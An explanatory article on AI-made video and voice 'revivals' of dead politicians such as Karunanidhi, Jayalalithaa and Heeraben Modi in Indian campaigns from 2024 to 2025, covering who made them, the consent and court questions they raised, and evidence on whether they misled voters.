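# AI revivals of dead leaders in Indian election campaigns, 2024–2025

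## How Karunanidhi and Jayalalithaa were brought into the 2024 campaign

Before India's 2024 general election, the two main parties in the southern state of Tamil Nadu used artificial intelligence (AI) to imitate dead leaders. The Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK) showed its supporters AI-made videos of M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018. The All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (AIADMK) released a recording in the voice of J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016. AI revivals like these are AI-made video or audio clips in which a dead person appears to say things they never said. They are a type of deepfake, which is any AI-made or AI-altered media that imitates a real person, whether or not it is labelled or meant to deceive. The election ran from 19 April to 1 June and chose the members of the Lok Sabha, the directly elected lower house of India's parliament.

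C. N. Annadurai founded the DMK, as NDTV's *DMK's Annadurai 'Endorses' Vijay In AI Video, DMK Says 'Cheap Tactic'* states, though some press reports, including The Nation Thailand's *Deepfake videos and images grow ahead of Indian polls, stirring unease* (2024), credit Karunanidhi. Karunanidhi later led the party for nearly fifty years, according to Daily Mirror's *Karunanidhi; From Film Script Writer to Tamil Nadu Chief Minister*, and served five terms as chief minister. He had made his name as a screenwriter. A veteran journalist recalls in South First's *Celebrating 100 years of Kalaignar* (2024) that books of film dialogue became popular after *Parasakthi* (1952), when the public had previously known only books of song lyrics. In the 1970s the film star M. G. Ramachandran, or MGR, broke with Karunanidhi and formed the AIADMK. Jayalalithaa, an actress, later led that party, and her followers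 called her Amma, "Mother".

Their successors had no such following. M. K. Stalin, the DMK's president and the state's chief minister in 2024, is Karunanidhi's son. According to South First's *Election, AI strategists and borrowed charisma* (2025), many people saw him as a crowned leader more than a natural one. Edappadi K. Palaniswami, the AIADMK's general secretary, had no family claim to the leadership. He rose after Jayalalithaa's death by allying with her aide V. K. Sasikala, whom many still regard as Jayalalithaa's real heir.

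Sumanth Raman, a political commentator in Chennai, explained the dead leaders' appeal in Al Jazeera's *How AI is resurrecting dead Indian politicians as election looms* (2024). Raman said that actors had founded more than half a dozen parties in Tamil Nadu over thirty years, and that audiences who had watched them play larger-than-life characters put them on a pedestal. Today's politicians, he said, face scrutiny every day and never acquire that aura. This is one observer's reading, and later events count against part of it. NDTV's *AI-Generated Video Impersonating Vijay Triggers Scam Alert In Tamil Nadu* shows that C. Joseph Vijay, a film star, was chief minister by September 2026, so Tamil cinema was still producing mass leaders. In early 2024, however, neither the DMK nor the AIADMK had a living leader of that kind.

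Indian campaigns had used artificial appearances before 2024, but always of living politicians. In 2014 Narendra Modi addressed rallies as a 3D hologram, a precedent that DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, discusses alongside the AI videos of 2024. In 2020 Manoj Tiwari, a politician in Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), approved lip-synced AI videos of himself campaigning in English and Haryanvi, neither of which he speaks.

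### Making the Karunanidhi videos

The best-documented clip was made for a book launch in January 2024 by Senthil Nayagam, founder of Muonium, a small AI media firm in Chennai. Nayagam described the work to Al Jazeera. He trained a speech model on publicly available recordings of Karunanidhi to make a voice clone, which can read any text aloud in Karunanidhi's voice. Countercurrents' *Electoral Disinformation Thrives in an Unregulated AI Landscape* (2025) reports that Muonium can work from about 20 minutes of speech and a few photographs. Nayagam recreated Karunanidhi as he looked in the 1990s. Karunanidhi gave his last public interview in 2016, before his voice coarsened and his body grew frail, and a party that wants to stir its members has an obvious reason to prefer showing him when he was younger.

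Local rank-and-file DMK activists supplied the script, and party personnel vetted it. The organisers then projected the recording on a large screen before a live audience. It showed Karunanidhi in his usual black sunglasses, white shirt and yellow shawl, and a label identified it as AI-generated. Nothing in the video was interactive or improvised, so the audience heard only what the party had vetted.

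It is less clear who ordered the clip. Al Jazeera reported that the team of T. R. Baalu, the DMK politician who wrote the book, had approved it. Nayagam told Vandinika Shukla, a fellow at the online magazine Tech Policy Press, that the film industry had contacted Muonium about a private event and that the video then "quickly became viral and political" (*The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India*, 2024). These accounts could both be true if someone in the film industry ordered the clip and Baalu's team approved it. But party activists supplied the script and party officials checked it, so it was political before the video went viral.

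Al Jazeera found that the voice sounded close to the real thing, but the lips did not quite match the words. Nayagam blamed a lack of high-quality video of Karunanidhi, which meant the firm had to use whatever it could find online. The DMK showed a second video, labelled as AI, at a youth conference that same week. It looked better but was still inconsistent around the mouth. Raman thought it "pretty ordinary as an effort" and said that the AI available at the time could do better.

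The DMK's own digital media wing, not Muonium, produced that second video, according to party spokesman Dharanidharan Selvam. People often miss this distinction, partly because Nayagam is the one reporters interview. "We accidentally started the trend with this video," he told Sky News. An entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, adds to the confusion. *Deepfakes of Deceased Indian Politicians for Election Campaigning Are Increasingly Being Deployed* lists both Muonium and The Indian Deepfaker, Divyendra Singh Jadoun's business in Rajasthan, as alleged developers, but the two news reports behind the entry connect only Muonium with Karunanidhi.

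### What the DMK had him say

Karunanidhi first reappeared in an AI-generated video in September 2023. Al Jazeera reports that it was shown at a local media event, while The News Minute reports in *Kanniyakumari Congress candidate has his deceased father’s deepfake campaigning for him* that it was shown at Karunanidhi's centenary celebrations. These may be the same event, since the centenary year had begun that June. Neither outlet quotes the speech in the video.

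Karunanidhi's next appearance was openly part of the election campaign. On 21 January 2024, the DMK's youth wing met in Salem, where the party launched its national campaign before a crowd of 500,000. A three-minute video, set to rousing music, had him complain that the states had lost hard-won rights during ten years of BJP rule and urge young members to fight for a democratic future. According to The Nation Thailand, the loudest applause came when he scolded the Modi government for "robbing the state" of its share of public funds. Selvam said the aim was to "encourage and enthuse the cadres".

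Baalu's book launch took place two days later. (The Nation Thailand puts the events a month apart, but Al Jazeera dates the launch to 23 January.) In this eight-minute speech, the AI Karunanidhi first congratulated Baalu, an old friend, on his autobiography. Much of the rest was about Karunanidhi's son, Stalin. It recalled his conduct in the pandemic, "The nation knows the way you fought to save the lives of people", and praised the state government's record, citing student debt written off, cash for the poor, policies for women and new investment. Several Tamil news channels carried the speech live to viewers beyond the party gathering.

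The DMK revived Karunanidhi again after the election, at the party's 75th anniversary in Chennai on 17 September 2024. A one-minute augmented-reality video placed him in a big chair in the front row, next to the real Stalin, and the audience saw the combined picture on a screen. The Hindu's *Augmented reality, AI bring late Karunanidhi alive on stage* (2024) reported cheers when the cloned voice greeted the crowd as "Dear brethren who are valued above my life". The voice then credited Stalin with bringing the party to power by following "the path laid down by Anna" (Annadurai), and added, "The word Stalin is synonymous with hard work." South First attributes the clip to Muonium.

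Whatever the occasion, the reported speeches return to Stalin or to the DMK's quarrel with the BJP. The AI Karunanidhi vouches for his son to people who already belong to the party.

### The Jayalalithaa audio

The AIADMK responded with an AI-generated voice clip of Jayalalithaa on 24 February 2024, which would have been her 76th birthday. NDTV's *I Am For People* (2024) reported the release that day, though Editorji's *AIADMK releases AI-generated voice of late Tamil Nadu CM Jayalalithaa* (2024) dates it to 23 February. The party posted the clip, about a minute long, on its official X account. Intentionally or not, it avoided the moving likeness that had worked poorly for the DMK by using only sound. News reports of the release do not name the clip's maker.

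Editorji printed the script in English. Jayalalithaa introduces herself and thanks "this technology, which gave me a chance to speak to you". This disclosure is part of the speech, so it stays with the file when people forward it. She recalls the welfare schemes of her party's governments, then says the national government is "betraying us" and calls the DMK's state government "corrupt and useless". She asks party members to follow her path and to "strengthen the hands of brother" Palaniswami, and closes with a version of her old catchphrase about being there because of the people and for the people.

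The line about the brother mattered most for Palaniswami. Stalin was Karunanidhi's son, whereas Palaniswami had to compete with Sasikala for Jayalalithaa's legacy, and the clip showed Jayalalithaa favouring him. The AIADMK later used its founder, MGR, in the same way. At a centenary event for MGR's widow Janaki, who had briefly been chief minister, the party showed an AI video in which MGR called Palaniswami "beloved younger brother" and appealed to members to stay united, as DT Next's *MGR’s AI presence lights up ex-CM Janaki’s centenary fest* describes.

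By June 2025, South First reported, the AIADMK was in alliance with the BJP, which led the national government that the party had used Jayalalithaa's AI-generated voice to accuse of betrayal. A revived leader can express only the view the party held when it wrote the script, and cannot explain a later change of allies as a living politician can.

### Did Karunanidhi endorse candidates?

Several accounts of the election say that the AI Karunanidhi endorsed candidates. Sky News described Nayagam's deepfake as "endorsing various candidates" on the campaign trail, and Al Jazeera Journalism Review's *How AI Synthesised Media Shapes Voter Perception* wrote that both parties used their dead leaders for "speeches and endorsements". Neither account names a candidate he endorsed.

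In the lines that press reports quote from the videos, the AI Karunanidhi praises his son Stalin, who led the party and the state, and congratulates Baalu on a book. Baalu stood for the Lok Sabha that spring, so the book launch is the closest thing to a candidate endorsement on record, but none of the quoted lines ask anyone to vote for him. The DMK may have intended to go further. Local media reported in January that its leaders were considering AI campaign speeches by Karunanidhi, and in March Selvam promised more AI content as the election approached. The coverage so far supports saying that the AI Karunanidhi endorsed his son's leadership, but it doesn't document any clip in which he names candidates and asks for votes.

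The Jayalalithaa audio has been exaggerated in a similar way. Index on Censorship's *How artificial intelligence is influencing elections in India* (2024) says she endorses "current candidates" in it, but the printed script mentions only Palaniswami, who was not running for a Lok Sabha seat.

A video of a dead politician endorsing a candidate did appear in Tamil Nadu that April, from a different party. H. Vasanthakumar, a businessman who represented the Kanniyakumari constituency for the Indian National Congress, died of Covid-19 in August 2020. His son Vijay Vasanth won the by-election in 2021 and was defending the seat. Four days before voting began, a video of the father appeared on Instagram, Index on Censorship reported. Vasanthakumar wears a shawl in the Congress colours, speaks of having "departed physically", and regrets that he could not finish his work for the constituency. He then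 presents Vijay as "my heir" and as a second chance to finish it. The speech, which The News Minute translated at length, is clearly an appeal to vote for Vijay.

Vijay Vasanth's spokesperson told Reuters that the candidate's team had created the clip with AI, according to Kalra, Vengattil and Pandya in *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election*. The Quint ran the video through two detection tools for its fact-check, *This Video of H Vasanthakumar Campaiging For His Son is a Deepfake*, and both flagged it as AI-generated. The man in the video also mentions his own death, which is further evidence that the footage is not real. The News Minute also found an endorsement in neighbouring Kerala, a 28-second Instagram story in which the late communist leader E. K. Nayanar sought support for V. Joy, a candidate in Attingal constituency.

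Two other clips from the same months were not revivals, though they often appear in lists of them. On 17 April the BJP posted footage of Karunanidhi urging people to go from house to house asking for votes, and used it to seek votes for its own candidates. The News Minute's *BJP uses video of Karunanidhi to seek votes for themselves* makes clear that the recording was old and genuine. In West Bengal the Communist Party of India (Marxist) released an AI video of Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee, a former chief minister of the state. Bhattacharjee was alive and, unlike a dead leader, could have objected to the script. He was 80 and too ill to appear in public, and had agreed to the use of his face and voice, according to SFLC.in's *CPI(M) 2024 video*.

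### The trade in dead leaders

Muonium came to politics through entertainment. Nayagam told Shukla that the firm had experimented with what film fans would like, and had recreated a song of the actor Rajinikanth in the voice of S. P. Balasubrahmanyam, a singer who died during the pandemic. This led to a legal dispute, and to requests from people who wanted dead relatives revived. Political interest grew in September 2023, after Nayagam posted a clip of Modi's radio programme with the prime minister's voice cloned in eight languages. By early 2024, low-level functionaries from several parties were in touch with the firm about revivals. Nayagam thought Tamil Nadu was promising because "all the big leaders of each party are no more".

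AI clips were sold to parties on their low cost and their ability to draw attention. Voters in the state expect a spectacle, and a rally takes money and weeks of organisation. "Bringing crowds is a difficult thing," Nayagam told the news agency AFP, in a report that ran as The Star's *Ghost in the machine*, and he asked how many times a party could put on a laser or drone show. On the buyer's side, Selvam said the DMK wanted AI clips as entertainment to draw crowds. Nayagam told The Nation Thailand that a visual-effects artist would once have needed three days to make such a video, and that AI had cut the time and cost to a fraction.

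Muonium's fee for Karunanidhi is not public, but the prices of a competitor, Jadoun, suggest the scale. WIRED reported that Jadoun charged 125,000 rupees (about $1,500) for a digital avatar and 60,000 rupees ($720) for a voice clone, less than the big political consultancies asked. For 100,000 rupees, Jadoun would also send a finished clip to as many as 400,000 people on WhatsApp. Nayagam, who sells AI himself, claimed that each candidate was willing to spend over a million rupees ($12,000) on it.

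The figure most often cited for this business is $60 million. Diggaj Mogra, a director of the political consultancy Jarvis Consulting, gave it to Al Jazeera as an estimate of the election-year "market opportunity" for all AI campaign services, covering automated voice calls, text messages, avatars, personalised outreach and social-media material in many languages. Countercurrents later restated it as the value of India's "deepfake industry", which is much narrower, and attributed it to WIRED. Mogra's figure was a forecast of possible sales, and no one has published a separate figure for AI revivals of dead leaders.

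A second estimate is that parties would spend $50 million on AI-generated campaign material. Shukla and New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India’s Elections* both give this figure without saying who calculated it. Shukla also reports a forecast by the Center for Media Studies, an Indian non-profit, that total spending on the election would be $16 billion. Even the higher AI estimate is less than 0.5% of that total.

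The suppliers still expected the business to grow. A strategist in Bengaluru whose team had worked for parties on both sides in 2024 told South First that campaigners used to tell voters what an old leader would have wanted, and could now make a video of the leader saying it. He was counting on more orders for the 2026 state election. Some parties and candidates did increase their use of deepfake video in that campaign, according to Khaleej Times' *Use of AI, deepfakes, holograms to woo voters raises concerns* (2026).

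## Who can consent for a dead leader, and the Bihar video of Modi's mother

A party that wants to make a dead leader speak could rely on permission the leader gave while alive, or seek it from the leader's family or legal heirs, or from the leader's party. Arguments about "consent" tend to treat these as the same thing, but in Tamil Nadu they did not coincide.

There are no reports that Karunanidhi or Jayalalithaa ever agreed to an AI revival. They had little opportunity to, since both died before the first deepfakes in an Indian election campaign, those of Manoj Tiwari in 2020. Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee agreed to the use of his face and voice in 2024. He died that August, and it is unclear whether such permission remains valid after death.

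For Karunanidhi, family permission and party permission were much the same, because his son Stalin is the DMK's president. Party officials also vetted the script. If either a family or a party can consent for a dead man, the DMK had consent. But the clips praised Stalin himself, so his permission was no check on what the party had his father say.

In Jayalalithaa's case, the party and the legal heirs are different people. The AIADMK played her cloned voice at its headquarters after Palaniswami and other leaders had paid their tributes (India TV, 2024), and Palaniswami launched the party's election slogan on the same occasion (Deccan Herald, 2024). Deepa Jayakumar, the daughter of Jayalalithaa's brother, had claimed in court to be her aunt's Class I heir, the first rank in Hindu succession law, according to Justice Subbiah's judgment in *Deepa Jayakumar vs A.L. Vijay* (2021). In 2020 the Madras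 High Court had recognised Deepa and her brother Deepak as heirs to Jayalalithaa's property. Press reports of the voice clip describe a party event and don't mention anyone contacting either of them.

In the entertainment business, families do expect to be asked. The family of S. P. Balasubrahmanyam, the singer whose voice Muonium had also recreated, sent a legal notice to the makers of the Telugu film *Keedaa Cola* for cloning his voice without consent. The family demanded an apology, compensation and royalties, according to OECD's *SP Balasubrahmanyam's Family Takes Legal Action Over Unauthorized AI Voice Recreation* (2024). The notice was only a demand, though, and Indian courts have not favoured relatives who make such demands.

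### Ascribing opinions to the dead

Amber Sinha, a senior fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, told Al Jazeera that a living person approving synthetic audio or video is quite different from using it to "resurrect a dead person and ascribe opinions to them". Sinha compared AI clips with the pictures of Jawaharlal Nehru, Indira Gandhi and Rajiv Gandhi that the Indian National Congress has long used in its campaigns. Both use a dead person's popularity, Sinha said, but the clips also attribute new messages to that person.

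Campaign makers reply that parties already did this whenever they told voters what an old leader "would have wanted". A Bengaluru strategist made this point to South First under the name Shantanu, adding that viewers know the clips are AI-generated and that nobody is trying to "bluff the public".

This reply works only if viewers take the clip as the party talking about its leader, which is why Shantanu stresses that they know it is AI. The party must also have some basis for its claim about the leader's wishes, and changing "he would have wanted" to "I want" must not add anything to that claim.

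The weak premise is that a clip merely restates the party's view, and the sellers' own pitches count against it. Nayagam, Muonium's founder, told Al Jazeera that attributing a statement to a particular person "gives more value to it". He told South First that the nostalgia of hearing MGR's voice makes people forget their problems for a while. A party would have little reason to buy a clip that only repeated its own view. Shantanu says his team studies a leader's history, speeches and catchphrases, then combines them with the message the client wants to convey. The opinion therefore comes from the client, though the research may supply the manner. Sandeep Shastri, a political scientist, described this to South First as deciding on a line and then "manufacturing emotional legitimacy" for it.

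Those on Sinha's side who object on behalf of the dead also have to assume that people keep an interest, after death, in what others have them say. Devika Malik, a technology policy consultant in Delhi, seems close to this view, having told Al Jazeera that consent matters ethically even though India has no enshrined rights for the dead. Someone who doubts that the dead have interests can still object for the sake of the living, such as relatives, or followers who give the leader's word special weight. Either way, objectors have to explain why a feature film is different, since screenwriters also invent lines for dead politicians. The best answer is probably that an actor is visibly somebody else, while a voice clone is built to sound like the person, a difference that labeling the clone reduces but doesn't remove.

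The party has more basis for some of the words it gives a dead leader than for others. It is fairly safe to guess that Karunanidhi would have been proud of his son. But Jayalalithaa's legacy is still disputed, and the clip used her voice to make one side's claim that she would have chosen Palaniswami to carry on her work.

### What the courts have held

India has no general statute on the voice or likeness of the dead. As of September 2026, it also had no single law on the unauthorised cloning of a living person's face, voice and movements, although it could require labels and order fast takedowns, according to Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced*.

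Under the Indian Penal Code, and since July 2024 under the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita that replaced it, a statement about a dead person can be criminal defamation if it would have harmed the person's reputation in life and the speaker intends it to hurt the feelings of the family or other near relatives. A clip in which Karunanidhi praises Stalin meets neither condition. Mirza Faizan Asad, a legal expert, told South First that a deceptive clip might also count as misrepresentation or election malpractice, but called the subject "a very grey area".

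Deepa Jayakumar's case tested whether an heir can forbid a portrayal. She sued in 2019 to stop two productions about her aunt begun without her consent: *Thalaivi*, a feature film by the director A. L. Vijay (not the film star turned politician), and *Queen*, a web series. A single judge refused an interim injunction that December, finding her claim to exercise her aunt's rights "tenuous and amorphous at this stage" and leaving the final answer to a trial. An earlier ruling, the Jalaram Bapa case, had favoured letting any descendant block a work in advance. The judge declined to follow it, fearing that distant relatives would come forward and end artistic freedom.

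On appeal in April 2021, two judges gave a much more definite answer. Subbiah, writing for both, held that a person's privacy, reputation and personality right end at death, and that heirs cannot inherit a reputation "like a movable or immovable property". The judges drew on a 2007 decision about a television serial on the bandit Veerappan, and on a passage from the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment that describes privacy as a right that is born and dies with the human being. They added that, because of the constitutional guarantee of free speech, the film-makers did not have to get Deepa's consent first.

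In July 2023, the Delhi High Court considered whether the father of Sushant Singh Rajput, a Bollywood actor who died in 2020, could stop the streaming of *Nyay: The Justice*, a film about his son's life. In *Krishna Kishore Singh vs Sarla A Saraogi & Ors* (2023), Justice Hari Shankar reviewed the Madras decision and held that Rajput's rights to privacy, publicity and personality were "not heritable" and had died with him. Even if the film had defamed Rajput, his father could not have inherited the claim, because the wrong would have been personal to the actor.

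Both rulings were on interim injunctions, and neither concerned AI. Not all of their reasoning would apply to an AI revival. Hari Shankar also relied on the film's use of published information that nobody had challenged when it first appeared, and a party that invents a speech for a dead leader could not use that defence. But the holding that the rights die with the person does not depend on what the film contains. On that reasoning, Deepa probably could not have stopped the AIADMK's voice clip, and the party did not need her permission. Apart from a consent clause in the Election Commission's instructions to parties, the case for asking the family is ethical. The same reasoning makes it hard to see how a party could inherit a leader's personality rights if a niece cannot.

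### The dream video in Bihar

The fullest legal test of an AI revival came from a different state and involved a woman who had never been in politics. Bihar, in northern India, elected a new state assembly in November 2025, and its parties were using AI heavily well before then. Rizwan and Srivastava (2025), in *Loudspeakers To Language Models*, interviewed the people making the clips:

- The Janata Dal (United), the party of chief minister Nitish Kumar, made 16 or 17 videos in-house in which Chacha Chaudhary, a comic-book hero, admires the state's new roads. One drew more than 400,000 views and carried no AI label.
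- The BJP trained volunteers on free tools. One exercise turned Lalu Prasad Yadav, the veteran leader of the rival Rashtriya Janata Dal (RJD), into an eight-year-old.
- The RJD stitched AI clips of seven or eight seconds into longer reels. One of its workers put the cost of a one-minute video at 2,000 to 3,000 rupees (roughly $23 to $34).
- Congress had a singing monkey in a T-shirt, aimed at first-time voters. One of its reels, accusing the Election Commission of stealing votes, reached nearly 4 million views.

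A consultancy, Political Hub, was also making videos of Modi speaking local dialects and sending them directly to voters on WhatsApp. Its director admitted that the videos had no watermark and that voters often could not tell them from real speeches.

None of the clips that Rizwan and Srivastava describe revives a dead politician. No AI revival of one is documented from the Bihar campaign, even of obvious candidates such as Karpoori Thakur, a former chief minister, and Ram Vilas Paswan, who founded his own party. This is weak evidence that none existed, because the article appeared in August, with more than two months of campaigning left, and reporters could easily have missed a clip that circulated only on local WhatsApp groups. The documented revival is of Heeraben Modi, the prime minister's mother, who died in December 2022 aged 99.

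The Bihar unit of Congress posted the 36-second video on X on 10 September 2025. The caption translates as "Mother comes in Sahab's dream", where "Sahab" (roughly "sir") means Modi. A man resembling Modi dreams of a woman resembling Heeraben, who rebukes him. In the translation in Patna Press' *Patna HC Cracks Down on Congress AI Video Targeting PM Modi's Mother* (2025), she complains that he made her queue during demonetisation, the 2016 withdrawal of high-value banknotes, and then turned a foot-washing into short videos for social media. She says he is now playing politics in her name in Bihar and asks, "How low will you stoop in the name of politics?" Mishra's *Patna HC orders Congress to take down AI-generated video* (2025) notes that the video bore the words "AI GENERATED". It had 7.1 million views by the morning of 17 September, according to Scroll.

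Heeraben was already an issue in the campaign. Deccan Herald's *Gandhiwadi or Gaaliwadi?* recounts that about two weeks earlier, people allegedly chanted abuse at Modi and his mother from the stage of a Congress–RJD rally in Darbhanga. Modi called the insult to her an affront to all the nation's mothers, sisters and daughters, and said she had no political affiliations. The line about playing politics in her name looks like a retort to his remarks.

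BJP leaders called the video an insult to women, blamed the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi and demanded that the Election Commission act. Delhi police registered a case on 13 September after a BJP worker complained that the video was defamatory and insulted the dignity of women. Pawan Khera, the Congress publicity chief, replied that a mother was only teaching her son to do the right thing, and asked, "where is the disrespect?" Khera was treating the rebuke as Heeraben's own, although Congress had written it. Heeraben left no political record from which anyone could work out what she "would have wanted" to say about Bihar, whereas a party reviving its own leader can at least point to decades of speeches.

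Congress could have made a better argument. The dream setting and the label both show that the scene is invented, and satirists have always made up dialogue to criticise people in power. On this view, the video used Modi's mother only as a device for criticising him. This fairly answers the charge of deception, but not Sinha's objection, because the clip's force depends on the rebuke coming from his mother.

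In a petition to the Patna High Court, Vivekanand Singh called the video a "defamatory publication" and said it broke the limits that the Representation of the People Act, India's main election law, places on parties, according to NDTV's *Remove PM Modi's Mother's AI Video, Patna High Court Tells Congress* (2025). On 17 September, Acting Chief Justice P. B. Bajanthri and Justice Alok Kumar Sinha ordered the respondents to stop circulating the video until further orders. The court also issued notices to Gandhi, the Election Commission and the companies behind Facebook, X and Google. The Bihar Congress deleted its post.

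According to a summary by the legal publisher SCC Online, the judges took the preliminary view that a democracy founded on dignity, liberty and fraternity could not accept a video that humiliated "a sizeable class of persons". The summary does not name that class, though the BJP's complaints suggest mothers, or women generally. The reasoning it describes had little to do with Heeraben's own rights. The bench left several questions for later, including how the constitutional rights to dignity, reputation and equality affect the limits of free speech. A central government lawyer told Mishra that the video was "prima facie defamatory and derogatory". Accounts of the case sometimes treat this as the court's finding, but the phrase does not appear in SCC Online's summary.

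The order protects living people, so it does not contradict the Madras and Delhi rulings on inheritance, but it is harder to reconcile with them on remedies. Hari Shankar had concluded that the proper remedy is damages, not a ban, even when a portrayal is defamatory. The Patna bench stopped the video at an early stage of the case. SCC Online lists lawyers appearing for the petitioner, the Election Commission and the central and state governments, but none for Congress. The judges listed the case again for 15 October 2025. No report of that hearing or of a final ruling has come to light, so the interim order is the last known ruling, and it is weak authority for any general rule about reviving the dead.

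### Rival claims to Annadurai and MGR

Heeraben belonged to no party, but in the same month a party in Tamil Nadu used AI to revive its rival's founder. The Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam (TVK), the party of the film star Vijay, released a video of C. N. Annadurai, who had led the DMK to power in 1967. In the two-and-a-half-minute video, NDTV reported, the AI Annadurai tells Vijay that the young people who backed Annadurai in 1967 "are behind you", and calls on Vijay to lead. He accuses those who ruled "with my name and picture" of working to advance their sons, and attacks the DMK over liquor sales.

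Some of the script has a basis in Annadurai's record. He opposed the imposition of Hindi, and the state enforced prohibition when he was chief minister. The endorsement of Vijay has no such basis, because Annadurai died in 1969, five years before Vijay was born. Presenting the endorsement alongside Annadurai's known views makes it seem more credible.

A. Saravanan, a DMK spokesman, called the video "a cheap tactic for political gain" and said that using AI for social good was fine but using it for politics was misuse. This was hard to take seriously from the DMK, which had opened its 2024 national campaign with an AI Karunanidhi. On 15 September 2025, Annadurai's birth anniversary, Stalin released an AI-generated video of Annadurai with a message about the movement's legacy (Lokmat Times, *CM Stalin pays tribute to DMK founder Annadurai with AI-generated video*, 2025). The DMK also responded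 to the TVK's video within two days with an AI video of its own. The Federal's *AI-driven political campaigns heat up Tamil Nadu 2026 election battle* describes it as a video in Stalin's voice about the social reformer Periyar, whom Vijay also claims as a guide, while NDTV's *Tamil Nadu Polls Turn Theatrical As Parties Use AI to Revive* calls it a video of Periyar.

The AIADMK has been just as possessive. On 3 March 2024, eight days after it released Jayalalithaa's cloned voice, its senior leader D. Jayakumar condemned the BJP's Puducherry unit for using images of MGR and Jayalalithaa on social media. Udayavani's *AIADMK slams BJP for 'hijacking' its icons MGR, Jayalalithaa* (2024) quotes him calling it "cheap politics". The images involved no invented speech, so his complaint must have been about who may use a dead leader at all.

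A party that has revived its own leader cannot consistently say that AI has no place in politics. It can say that only a dead leader's own party may speak for him, which would permit the DMK's Karunanidhi and rule out the TVK's Annadurai. But in Tamil Nadu it is not always clear which party is the outsider. MGR named his breakaway party, the AIADMK, after Annadurai, so two parties have claimed him for half a century. A complaint about content, for instance that a clip contradicts what the leader believed or degrades him, is easier to defend because it requires no claim to his legacy. A party that makes this complaint has to accept the same test for its own scripts. M. Veerapandian, the state leader of the Communist Party of India, objected to content in June 2026 when he condemned obscene AI images of both Karunanidhi and Vijay, according to Maalai Malar's report on leaders misrepresented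 through AI.

By October 2026, Vijay was chief minister and the argument had moved on to MGR. That month R. B. Udhayakumar, a former AIADMK minister, objected to an AI video that showed MGR in conversation with Vijay. According to the headline of Dinamani's report (2026), he asked what the connection was between the two men. Palaniswami has a real connection to MGR because he leads the party MGR founded. At the AIADMK's own event, an AI MGR had called him "beloved younger brother", but the connection does not show that MGR would have used those words.

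## Whether the clips misled or moved voters

Critics accuse AI revivals of deceiving voters into believing the leader really said the words, and of swaying voters who know the clips are synthetic. Each accusation needs its own evidence.

### Could voters have been fooled?

Probably few people mistook the AI Karunanidhi for the real one. His death was well known, and in the book-launch clip the AI version praises Stalin's conduct during a pandemic that began two years after Karunanidhi died. A label or the script also made clear that the 2024 campaign revivals in Tamil Nadu were not old recordings.

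Voters who know that a person is dead can still mistake a cloned voice for an old recording if the clip mentions nothing that happened after the death. *AI and the Indian Election* (2024), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Vandinika Shukla on Schneier on Security, gives an example from early in the 2024 campaign. The BJP set an Instagram video of Modi to a patriotic song in the cloned voice of Mahendra Kapoor, a singer who died in 2008. Kapoor left many real recordings, so even a listener who knew he was dead would have had no reason to think this one was new.

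Labels are also easy to lose. A label in the corner of a video is lost if someone crops the picture or forwards only the sound, and a caption on X doesn't travel with the file when a user saves it and sends it on WhatsApp. Jayalalithaa's spoken disclosure is harder to lose, but anyone can cut it out. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can easily remove every known kind of watermark. It still recommends that AI tools add visible or audible marks by default, because many creators would leave them in and removing one can be evidence of an intent to deceive.

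Without a label, viewers have to judge for themselves whether a video is real. *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. In the experiment, at Utah Valley University, 632 Americans watched either a real or an AI-generated video for or against an invented ballot measure on housing assistance. They learned only afterwards that the video might be fake. Of those who had watched a deepfake, 16.4% identified it and 58.7% thought it was real. People who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than people who were not familiar at all. But the participants didn't know the speakers, so they lacked the best clue available to Tamil voters, who know that the leader in the video is dead.

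A voter who recognises the clip as AI can also come away with a false belief about the leader. Someone who knows that a computer produced Jayalalithaa's voice may still conclude that she had wanted Palaniswami to succeed her. An AI label does not correct this belief, because it covers only how the clip was made, not whether she held the opinion.

There are no documented cases of voters mistaking the Tamil Nadu revivals for real speeches. Schneier and Shukla concluded that Indian campaigns had mostly used AI constructively, to reach voters, and headed their discussion of both revivals "Deepfakes without the deception". *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections* (Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon, 2024) cites Project Shakti, a Google-backed fact-checking initiative, which found that only 2% of the content it examined was AI-generated. But these judgements are about the whole campaign,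 and nobody seems to have asked the people who watched or heard the revivals what they believed.

### Why creators make the AI obvious

Daepp and colleagues held 55 interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, 37 of them in India, where the fieldwork took place in June 2024, just after the election. The Indian group included political consultants, influencers, founders of AI firms, fact-checkers and journalists. They found that Indian creators of such material mainly wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. Jadoun, for instance, began adding a visible watermark after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused a national scandal.

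One consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, said his team had deliberately made an image of a candidate look cartoonish. He said viewers who understood the narrative "do not care whether the image is real". If he is right, an AI label protects the party from accusations of deception and barely weakens the message.

This is good evidence of what campaign makers were trying to do, but it only weakly supports the claim that it worked. Shrivastav sells persuasion, so he has an interest in saying it works. Daepp and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed mostly experts and elites, and that audiences' experiences need further research.

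### Whom a revival might move

Political scientist Sandeep Shastri told South First that this kind of AI strengthens people's existing views and does not change their preferences. He thought parties were using it to keep the support of their existing vote banks, and that nostalgia "wouldn't work as strongly on someone under 30". A voter aged 29 in 2024 was about 16 when Karunanidhi last left office and had not been born when MGR died. Jayalalithaa is a less clear case because she was chief minister until 2016 and many voters under 30 remember her.

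Sumanth Raman told Al Jazeera that the DMK's video "went to their party men so they lapped it up". This is a good reason to discount the applause at Salem and the YouTube comments calling the videos "super", since people who seek out a party's videos are likely to be sympathetic already. Dhanuraj and colleagues write that the Tamil Nadu revivals produced "veneration and adulation among the masses", but they offer no survey or viewing figures, and the documented cheering came from party events.

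Even if both men are right, a revival could affect an election without changing anyone's mind. A clip that raises morale, as the DMK meant its Salem video to do, might bring in votes by encouraging supporters to turn out and party workers to knock on doors.

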